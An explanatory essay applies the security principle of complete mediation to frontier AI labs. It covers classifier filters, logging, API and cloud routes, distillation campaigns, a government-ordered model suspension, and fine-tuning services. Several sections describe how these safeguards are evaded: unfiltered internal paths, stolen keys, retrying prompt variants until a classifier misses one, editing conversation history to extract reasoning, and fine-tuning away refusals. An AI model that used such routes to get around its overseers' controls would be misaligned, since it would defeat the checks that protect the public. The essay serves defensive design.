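# Whether frontier AI labs can mediate every path by which a model reaches users or staff

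## What complete mediation means for a model

Complete mediation is the computer security principle that every attempt to reach a protected resource must pass a check that cannot be bypassed. Engineers developed it in the 1970s for shared computers. With some adjustment, it also applies to frontier AI models, the most capable models available, built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company may decide that one of its models is too risky to use except behind a filter, under monitoring or after vetting. That decision applies to every route to the model, including routes the company did not foresee.

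In May 2025, Anthropic decided to put blocking classifiers around its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these classifiers, which are other language models that read the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of content, at first only content about biological weapons.

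For that decision to hold everywhere, the classifiers have to run in the chat product, when another company's cloud hosts the model, when a contractor rates its answers, when an engineer tries out an older version, and when a program rather than a person sends the request. Where the classifiers are off, someone with the authority to turn them off must have chosen to do so. Anthropic exempts some customers after vetting them by hand for legitimacy, compliance with policy and information security. The decision also holds only if nobody steals the model and runs it on their own machines.

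That last danger exists because a model is physically a set of files. The files hold its weights, which are numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as determining how the model processes inputs to generate outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, and a lab may keep many. Inference means running the weights on an input to get an output.

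Safeguards are the measures a lab places around a model to limit harm, such as classifiers, monitoring and account checks. Most run as separate software on the lab's servers, so a copy of the weights does not include them. Anthropic notes that whoever steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without monitoring or filters. Training a model to refuse changes the weights themselves, so a copy keeps that training, but Anthropic expects that further training could probably remove the refusals easily.

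### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel of specialists who studied the problem. The panel worried most about malicious users who write programs to get at data they aren't allowed to see. Locking the computer room doesn't stop these users, because they have legitimate accounts.

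The panel proposed a reference monitor, which controls how subjects (users and programs) access objects (data, programs, devices and areas of memory). The policy is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the kinds of access allowed, such as read, write or execute. Whenever a subject requests access to an object, the monitor checks the request against the cell and allows or refuses it.

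Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

- **Always invoked.** No access may skip the check. If some program has to skip it, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements itself.
- **Tamperproof.** Nobody subject to the check may alter or disable it. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) counts alteration by hand as well as by program.
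- **Verifiable.** The mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the system meets the other two requirements.

The clause about exempt programs matters for AI labs because any internal tool they allow to use the model without the filter becomes part of what engineers now call the trusted base, the set of parts whose failure could break the policy.

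A reference monitor must meet all three requirements. Anderson's example is a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the operating system GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. The register was simple, and on machines of this type only privileged software could change its contents. But a program that wanted to read or write a file had to call the operating system, most of which ran in a privileged state where the hardware suspended the check, so the check was not "always invoked". If GCOS III itself is treated as the monitor, because it took over where the register stopped, it fails the other two requirements. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and several test break-ins had succeeded, so it was not "tamperproof".

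A lab's filter can fail in the same ways. Engineers can lock it down and test it thoroughly, then launch a second service that never calls it. They can route every request through it but leave a setting that any developer can change. Or they can route every request through it and lock the settings, but be unable to verify that such a large piece of software does what they intended.

In 1975, three years after the Anderson report, Saltzer and Schroeder gave complete mediation its name and its usual wording in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. They added that a system that saves time by remembering an earlier approval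 must update it when the person's authority changes.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that some of the principles, such as giving each user the fewest privileges the job needs, had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A lab that tries to mediate every path to a model is therefore attempting something that designers of ordinary computer systems mostly gave up on.

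### Subjects and objects in an AI lab

A lab has to protect both the model's weights and the ability to run them. It should treat these separately, because a policy may let someone run a model a million times but never copy it. The kinds of access are roughly "run with the filter", "run without the filter", "train further" and "copy". Copying gives the most access, since a person with a copy can do all the others where no lab can check.

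The subjects are customers, staff, contractors, outside evaluators and other software. The model is also a subject when it works as an agent, calling tools and running code over many steps. It is then both what the lab protects and a source of requests. A monitor for agents has to sit outside the model, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues, because a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text that the rule should control.

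Filling in the table requires checking for indirect access. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of determining whether O'Hara can access file X. This requires checking his permission for X, whether he can change the list of permissions, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. For a lab, this means that an engineer who isn't allowed to run the model unfiltered, but is allowed to edit the filter's settings, can in effect run it unfiltered.

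The 1975 scheme fits a model poorly in one respect. It has the owner divide information into separate objects and protect each one uniformly, with salaries in one file and the phone list in another. A lab cannot separate the dangerous biology in a model's weights into its own file and lock it away. It has to guard the whole model and judge each request by its content, a type of protection that Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned but explicitly set aside.

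Anderson's description of the reference monitor also assumed that the system positively identifies every user at all times, that the site is physically secure and that nobody can tamper with the lines between user and machine. If a stranger uses a customer's stolen password, a monitor that works perfectly can still give the stranger the customer's access.

### Drawing the paths

A graph can represent a lab's situation. The starting points are all the places that hold a copy of the weights, and the end points are people and outside systems. Servers, gateways, websites and filters lie in between. Some of these are approved mediators, components that the lab has chosen to apply its policy. Arrows show where a request or an answer can pass from one point to another.

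Mediation is complete if and only if removing the approved mediators from the drawing leaves no route from any copy of the weights to any person or outside system.

Take an invented lab with six paths:

| Path | Route from the weights | Approved mediator | Open after deletion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat product | production copy, server, filter, public user | filter | no |
| Developer interface | production copy, server, filter, customer's software | filter | no |
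| Cloud partner | partner's copy, partner's server, filter, partner's customers | partner's filter | no |
| Vetted customer | production copy, server, exemption check, named institute | exemption check | no |
| Staff assistant | production copy, server, staff gateway, employee | staff gateway | no |
| Rating site | older checkpoint, test server, login page, contractor | none | yes |

The vetted customer's path passes even though the answers are unfiltered, because the policy allows this customer to have them and a check confirms the customer's identity on each request. The rating site fails because its login page establishes who is asking but applies no rule about what the model may answer. The login page therefore does not count as a mediator, even if some people at the lab think of it as a control. The lab can repair the path by putting a filter on the test server, sending the contractors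 through the developer interface, or shutting the site down.

The test's weakness is that it can find an unguarded path only if somebody has drawn it. A lab that starts from its list of products will draw the first four rows, probably the fifth, and may well miss the sixth. It does better to list every copy of the weights and every machine that can run one, then work out who can send requests to each machine. The drawing also goes out of date, because each new copy adds a starting point and each new server can add arrows.

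Ordinary use will not expose the gap either because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, normal users do not try unwanted access paths. On the invented rating site, the contractors get their answers and nobody complains. Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy was to refuse access by default. If no server in the lab could load the weights until an approved filter was running on it, the same oversight would have produced a rating site that did not work, and somebody would have noticed the same day.

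It also helps to have fewer places where a path can start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how one country could confirm what another does with its models, and it arrives at the same requirement that monitors cover all inference. It proposes keeping the weights in a small number of data centres under very strong security. A rule about what a system may do does not itself provide any of this. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) proposes such rules for high-risk AI actions and lists complete mediation and the exclusion of alternative paths as assumptions about the deployment, so whoever runs the system has to make them true.

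### Ten paths at 95 per cent

Suppose that a lab has ten paths and that, for each one, the chance that it has put a working check there is 0.95. If the paths are independent, the chance that all ten have one is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a lab has a 95 per cent chance of mediating each of ten independent paths, it has about a 40 per cent chance of leaving at least one open. To be 95 per cent sure of mediating all ten, it would need a chance of about 99.5 per cent on each.

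Adding a path has the opposite effect to adding a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines defence-in-depth as several layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain if one fails. If two independent layers on one path each miss 5 per cent of bad requests, together they miss 0.25 per cent. A second path makes a failure more likely, because the safeguards on both paths must work.

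Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful. If each of ten paths has a 0.95 chance of being covered, and we assume nothing about how failures are related, the chance that all ten are covered could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the paths always fail together, and falls to 0.50 if no two are ever open at once, because the ten 0.05 chances of failure then add up to 0.50.

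Shared causes push the figure up. The paths at a lab use common code, common settings and the same few engineers, so one mistake tends to open several of them. The average number of open paths is still 0.5, but failures are more likely to happen together. If all ten paths always failed together, there would be a 5 per cent chance of all of them being open at once, compared with about one in ten trillion if they were independent. Competition for staff time pushes the figure down if work on the public product leaves less time for everything else. Shared causes seem likely to have the larger effect, though nobody has published the data that would settle it.

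The 0.95 is also a guess, which may matter more. If a lab is equally likely to be careful, covering each path with probability 0.99, or careless, covering each with probability 0.91, the average is still 0.95, and the chance that any given nine paths all have a check is about 0.67. A missing check on a tenth path is nine times as likely at a careless lab as at a careful one. Finding one therefore lowers the chance that the other nine all have checks to about 0.48, and adding the missing check does not bring that chance back to 0.67.

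In August 2026, after learning that its biological classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, Anthropic saw an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A single setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the two layers were not independent.

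### Whether the check runs and whether it is right

A check can run on every request and still give wrong answers. People often treat running the check and getting the right answer as one problem, partly because they nearly were in Anderson's system, which decided each request by looking it up in a table. Once the lookup happened, little else could go wrong. The table might contain a bad policy, but that was somebody else's responsibility. Irvine points out in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* that the concept is neutral about policy and leaves the organisation to decide what to enforce.

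Even with complete mediation, a lab's filter would sometimes misjudge whether a question about a pathogen comes from vaccine work or from something worse. "No classifier is perfect", Anthropic writes. It says that outside testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks (prompts that get past the protections) and that the filter will inevitably block some legitimate requests.

If 200,000 instructions were too many to analyse in 1972, then by the same standard a classifier that is itself a large language model cannot meet the "verifiable" requirement. A lab might be able to verify something smaller, a gate that releases no answer unless a classifier has approved it. Engineers could inspect the gate's code line by line, but they would have to measure the classifier by its error rates.

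The evidence for the two also differs. Hired attackers who spend a thousand hours on the chat product learn a lot about the classifier's judgement but almost nothing about the rating site. If they fail, that proves little even about the chat product. Anderson said of the break-in teams of his day that after an unsuccessful attempt "the security state of the system is unknown".

A lab also cannot average a filter's catch rate over all its traffic. If a filter catches 99 per cent of the prohibited requests it sees and runs on 90 per cent of the traffic, multiplying the figures gives 89 per cent. That would be the share of prohibited requests caught if the people making them picked their paths at random. But Anderson's malicious user looks for the path without a filter, where none of the requests are caught.

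## Public products, the API and cloud hosts

The public reaches a frontier model mainly by using the lab's own app, connecting software to the lab's API (application programming interface, a service that answers requests from other programs), or buying access from a cloud host such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

### One request from start to finish

A company's program might send a question over the API to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In simplified form, the request goes through an account check, a choice of model, an input classifier, the model, an output classifier, a log and sometimes a later review.

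For the account check, the program presents an API key, a secret string tied to the customer's account. The server uses the key to identify the account and check that it is in good standing. The lab needs this step to turn away strangers and ban abusers, but the key doesn't show who is using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, the Chinese company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot had in effect added a path to Claude that Anthropic had never approved, for customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

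Next, the server checks whether the account may use the model the program requested. Most customers may use Fable 5, but only a few may use Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Without this check, any customer could use the restricted model by entering its name.

The input classifier then judges the question. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic tells the user when this happens, and at launch it happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. If a classifier crashes or responds too slowly, the lab has to either refuse the request, which annoys paying customers, or let it through unfiltered, which most users would never notice.

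If the question passes, the model's training determines whether it answers or declines. That training is the only safeguard on this route that is in the weights. The output classifier then checks the answer and can block it. Its purpose is to catch harmful answers to questions that looked innocent. Without it, anyone who can disguise a question gets the whole answer.

Finally, the server logs the question and the answer. Without this step, the customer gets the same answer, but the lab can't look back at the exchange later. Automated systems search the logs for misuse, and people may review what the systems flag. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read these conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a second log that they cannot alter records each access. The review can lead Anthropic to ban an account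 or retrain a classifier. A lab that doesn't review its logs relies entirely on checks that each cover a single request.

### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much of a model's safety can lie outside its weights. In its launch post, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5" with safeguards lifted in some areas, and says it named them differently because of the safeguards. It repeated this when it restored both models after a suspension in June. "Same underlying model" would ordinarily mean the same weights, though Anthropic does not use the word "weights" in either post.

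The launch post set out three arrangements for this one model:

| Who gets it | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General customers (Fable 5) | on | on |
| Vetted cyber defenders (Mythos 5) | lifted | on |
| Selected biology researchers (planned at launch) | on | lifted |

In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. If the weights are the same, the whole difference comes from the software between the model and the customer. Refusal training can't account for much of it, because the cyber defenders who use Mythos 5 need it to do the work that Fable 5's classifiers block.

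So any server that loads these weights without the classifiers serves a model at least as unrestricted as Mythos 5, whatever name users see.

### Who keeps the logs on each route

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began to require that someone keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, on its own services and on other companies' clouds. It applies the rule to what it calls covered models, meaning Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic gives these arrangements for the different routes:

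| Route | Where the logs stay | How logging gets turned on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude apps, consumer plans | Anthropic | already on |
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | by workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | by workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud | customer enables it |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google's cloud | customer enables it |
| Microsoft Foundry | not specified | by Azure subscription |

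Two of these routes run through Amazon. Anthropic handles the logs on one, while the logs on the other stay in Amazon's cloud. A single program can also use several routes. For example, the logging rules for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, depend on which service the developer signed in through. A lab that listed its paths by product would list Claude Code once and miss these differences in logging.

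On Bedrock and Google's platform, customers can't use a covered model until they enable logging. This matches Saltzer and Schroeder's recommendation that systems refuse access by default.

Anthropic describes the blocking classifiers as part of Fable 5 wherever it is sold, but its launch post and retention policy do not specify whose servers run them on each cloud host. AI Radar, which summarises Amazon's announcements, reports that the logs on Bedrock exist to support Anthropic's monitoring. This suggests that Anthropic at least analyses the logs afterwards. If the classifiers run on Amazon's servers, Amazon's engineers and the settings they control are part of the trusted base.

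### The election answers

A dispute in autumn 2026 showed how hard it is for an outsider to tell which safeguards are active on a route. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a study of how chatbots answer voters' questions. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the study covered 151,872 answers from seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A week later, McQue (2026) covered the findings for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

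Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story, reports that 13.9 per cent of chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or out of date, including one in three of Claude's. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

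Both statements could be true. Some of Anthropic's election safeguards are default instructions, text that Claude.ai adds to a conversation before the user's first message. API requests don't include that text unless the developer adds something similar. If the answers were comparable, the missing safeguards made little difference to accuracy. But the nonprofit's comparison was internal. Anthropic also updated the Claude.ai instructions around the same time, so a comparison from before the update might not hold after it.

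Leaving these instructions off the API may be sensible, since a developer building a translation tool has no use for advice about polling places. But claims about safeguards should then specify which routes to the model they cover. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. Its Election Day figures are for Claude.ai, where more than 5 per cent of US conversations were about elections or voting. A voter who used another company's app built on the API may have had none of those safeguards.

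### Monitoring without keeping the data

Many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention, under which the lab discards each prompt and answer after analysing them. The lab can still run its classifiers, but it keeps no log, and some attacks can be detected only from a log.

Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Suppose the classifier misses 1 attempt in 200 and the attacker sends 300. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

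1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

In practice similar prompts tend to fail together, so the real figure would probably be lower. Still, a system that keeps no record of past prompts can't detect that a new one is the 299th version of the same prompt, while anyone reading the log would notice immediately. Logs also help reveal stolen keys, because the thief's use of the account looks different from the owner's. Anthropic's threat report lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways that state-linked researchers evade the company's controls.

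In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models, and many regulated customers couldn't easily use them. In September it announced a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities. They send any warning to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no one at Anthropic has to read the traffic. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from that autumn.

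This works well against a thief with a stolen key, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, or if an employee with access to the logs is. Anderson's "tamperproof" requirement is hard to meet here because the customer holds the logs and the keys. The customer also has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, and Anthropic's announcement does not describe what happens if nobody there acts on a warning.

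Anthropic presumably accepts this because the customers are large, identifiable companies, and because the new options don't change how the model behaves, so the blocking classifiers should still run. But until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention, and Anthropic has waived for them the monitoring across requests that it described as necessary in June.

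Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different approach from OpenAI, a system called Private Safety Processing that it was testing with early customers in August. It too lets customers keep their data on their own infrastructure, or hold the encryption keys to data that OpenAI stores. But it would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers behind it. If it works as described, OpenAI would at least learn of a problem that a customer had ignored or hidden, though it would have much less evidence for judging whether the alarm was false.

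### Distillation

Even if a lab keeps perfect logs and checks every request, it can lose much of what it is protecting through ordinary answers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own products. A competitor can do it too, by sending a great many questions and training on the answers. This gives the competitor some of the benefit of copying the weights without ever having access to them.

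In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without bad intent. By September, Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

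Filtering by topic doesn't stop distillation from passing on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says that in its own research, a distilled model could help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. The distilled model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. A question about sorting a database and its answer are harmless under any sensible policy, but training on a few million such answers can make another lab's model considerably more capable.

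The policy therefore has to set a limit on the total as well as on each request. rud.is (2026), a security blog, reports the definition in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. A distillation attack counts as successful if it meets two criteria:

- **Volume:** the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts.
- **Uplift:** training on them produces a real improvement on tests of coding, offensive cyber or biology in which the model works as an agent.

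If each exchange counts as one transcript, Alibaba's campaign at its peak would have passed the volume mark in about five minutes, with each account making about three exchanges. Any limit on individual accounts low enough to catch that would also stop ordinary customers. The lab has to use logs to work out that thousands of accounts belong to one organisation. Only the attacker can measure the uplift directly, so a lab has to estimate it, for example by running the distillation itself.

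Anthropic's defences act at several points along a request's path. It uses account metadata to link accounts to proxy services that resell access, and can require proof of identity. Classifiers screen for extraction attempts and can block them or, on Fable 5, send them to a weaker model. Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Users see a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and a small model shortens some of the other text Claude produces while working. Fable 5.1 also stops new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which attackers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

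These measures have had some effect. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to extract Fable 5's cyber skills and gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's best model because, according to Anthropic, they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Older models that a lab still sells are therefore another path to users, and the lab has no control over access to a competitor's models.

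### Switching a model off

Withdrawing a model is a good test of whether a lab mediates every route to it, because any route that still works afterward was outside the lab's control. Anthropic had to attempt a withdrawal three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* identifies the Department of Commerce as the source of the order. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic complied but argued that the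 technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The order required Anthropic to distinguish Americans from everyone else, which Anthropic's account check couldn't do. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for evaluating users' nationality. A mediator that lacks the information an access rule depends on can only allow or block all users.

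The software developer Simon Willison could still use Fable 5 over four and a half hours after the order arrived. He had it in Claude.ai and Claude Code at 9:01 pm, then ran a script that sent it a greeting over the API about once a minute (Willison, 2026). The script got an answer just before 9:58 pm and an error recommending Opus 4.8 at 9:59 pm.

That measurement is precise, but it covers only one account on one route. For the cloud hosts, The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot all lost the model at the same time, and that sessions already running began to fail. If so, the hosts did not keep accepting old approvals, which is the mistake Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. This report is weaker evidence than a timed log, though. Neither of Anthropic's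 posts explains how it cut off its own foreign employees, and a test through public accounts can't detect a copy still running inside the company.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to the cloud hosts later. Anthropic says the fix was a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Because this safeguard runs outside the model's weights, Anthropic could strengthen it in about two weeks without training a new model.

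## Fine-tuning endpoints and customised models

A fine-tuning endpoint is a service that lets a customer train a private variant of a lab's model without receiving the weights. An insurer might use one to make a model sort claims letters the way its staff do. The insurer uploads examples, the provider (the lab or a cloud host) trains the model on them, and the insurer uses the result over an API.

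Fine-tuning lets customers change the weights that the lab is protecting, whereas on the other public routes they use weights that the lab trained and tested. A lab's tests measure how one set of weights behaves, so results for the original model are weak evidence about the fine-tuned one. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on an old approval after a person's authority has changed. With fine-tuning, the model changes rather than the person's authority, but relying on the old approval is still a mistake.

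Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals, as Anthropic has noted about stolen weights. Microsoft says it checks variants partly because bad actors may try to adapt powerful models. Most customers only want a model that is better at a task such as sorting letters, but the provider can't tell from the original model's test results which variants have also changed in other ways.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. In Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), the company's vice president for employee experience reports that tuning on its human resources work raised successful task completion from 13 to 87 per cent, though some of that gain may come from the software around the models. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns customers that the method can't help a model that never succeeds at a task. But a model that succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten might usually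 succeed after fine-tuning.

### What customers can still train

Providers offer three main fine-tuning methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples of good answers. In preference tuning, the customer supplies pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a program, called a grader, that scores the model's answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

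OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to its schedule, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Existing variants run until OpenAI retires their base model. GPT-4.1 retires on 14 January 2027, so a variant of it trained just before the deadline would normally last little more than a week.

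Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, is letting customers fine-tune them for longer than OpenAI is. Under its retirement schedule, existing customers can train variants of several older OpenAI models until at least April 2027 and run them until October. In the month that OpenAI began closing its own fine-tuning service, Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available to customers it approves. If OpenAI mapped only the paths through its own servers, it would miss all of these variants.

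At Amazon, the only Claude model that customers can fine-tune is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* (AWS is Amazon's cloud business). Amazon also opens up its own Nova models. It added reinforcement fine-tuning for one of them in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025). The main offers are:

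| Provider | Model | Method | Who can train it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | supervised | recent users of the service, until January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o | supervised, preference | existing customers |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | reinforcement | existing customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | reinforcement | approved customers |
| Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | supervised | Bedrock customers |
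| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | supervised, reinforcement | Bedrock customers |
| Amazon | Nova, from early checkpoints | several | Nova Forge subscribers |

Google also still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models after OpenAI's announcement in May, according to the software company Tessl.

The age of these models limits the danger. A Claude 3 Haiku variant with weakened refusals is still only as capable as a model from March 2024. Anthropic did not put blocking classifiers around any model until more than a year after that. GPT-5 is more capable, but OpenAI plans to withdraw it from its own API on 11 December 2026 in favour of newer models.

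Nova Forge gives customers more access than the other services do. Subscribers get new Nova models before they are widely available, and can start from a pre-trained, mid-trained or post-trained checkpoint. Labs usually do most of their refusal training in post-training, so a customer who starts from a pre-trained checkpoint has few trained refusals to weaken. AWS supplies tools for training the model to follow its guidelines and for moderating the finished model's responses. Approved customers can adjust the moderation settings for two older Nova models, although AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* specifies that essential safeguards stay in place.

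### Where a check can sit

Anyone can modify published weights on their own machines, out of the lab's sight. A fine-tuning service keeps the work on the provider's servers. Microsoft, for example, trains variants of OpenAI's models only on its own computing capacity, never on machines that the customer manages. The provider can therefore put a check at every step, but each check misses something:

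| Step | What a check can examine | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload and screening | the customer's examples | the effect of training on them |
| Training | scores and sample answers on the customer's task | behaviour on other tasks |
| Evaluation | the variant's answers to test questions | answers to questions outside the test |
| Hosting | which variants exist and who may use them | what each variant will do |
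| Inference | each real question and answer | harm that depends on the user's purpose |

OpenAI screens the data automatically when the customer starts a training job. Once a file passes, the customer can use it again without delay. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about remembered approvals of this kind. If OpenAI tightened its screening rules, it would also have to cancel the old approvals. In reinforcement fine-tuning, screening the questions reveals less about the result, because what the model learns depends on which answers the grader rewards.

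After training, OpenAI tests the variant in 13 categories of content, such as hate, self-harm and violence. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the variant from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. OpenAI still advises customers to run their own evaluations.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks before and after training. Microsoft screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, then simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model to check for the same four categories. Customers can't change the thresholds, so these checks come close to meeting Anderson's "tamperproof" requirement. Microsoft keeps only a record of whether the model is deployable. That protects the customer's privacy, but a later reviewer can't tell how narrowly a model passed, or apply a stricter threshold without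 running the test again.

These categories are a poor match for the dangers that led labs to guard their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that company frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. None of these has its own category in OpenAI's test. The closest is probably "illicit", which OpenAI illustrates with advice on shoplifting. Microsoft's four categories are a worse match, though its description covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Microsoft may require more of the customers it approves for GPT-5. A variant could therefore pass either test without being asked about pathogens.

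One training job can also produce several usable models. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI saves a checkpoint at the end of each of the last three epochs (passes through the data), and the customer can use each one like the final model. With reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the best scores. It screens any snapshot that a customer makes by pausing a job. Its guides also describe a test of "the resulting model" but don't specify whether OpenAI tests every automatically saved checkpoint. OpenAI should test each one, because their weights differ.

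### Variants of variants

After a variant passes, the customer can copy it or use it to train new ones. OpenAI accepts a fine-tuned model as the base for another, and Amazon has done the same since October 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Microsoft lets a customer copy a checkpoint to another region or subscription within the same organisation and train it further there. Deleting the source doesn't affect the copy.

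An exact copy needs no new safety test, because its weights are the same, but it should still appear in the drawing of paths. If Microsoft found a fault in a variant and withdrew only that variant, the copy would stay in service. The provider needs a record of which variants came from which, so that it can withdraw a model along with every copy or variant derived from it. It should also test a model again after each round of further training. Several small changes that each look harmless may add up to a large one, so the provider should compare each variant with the original as well as with the version it was trained from.

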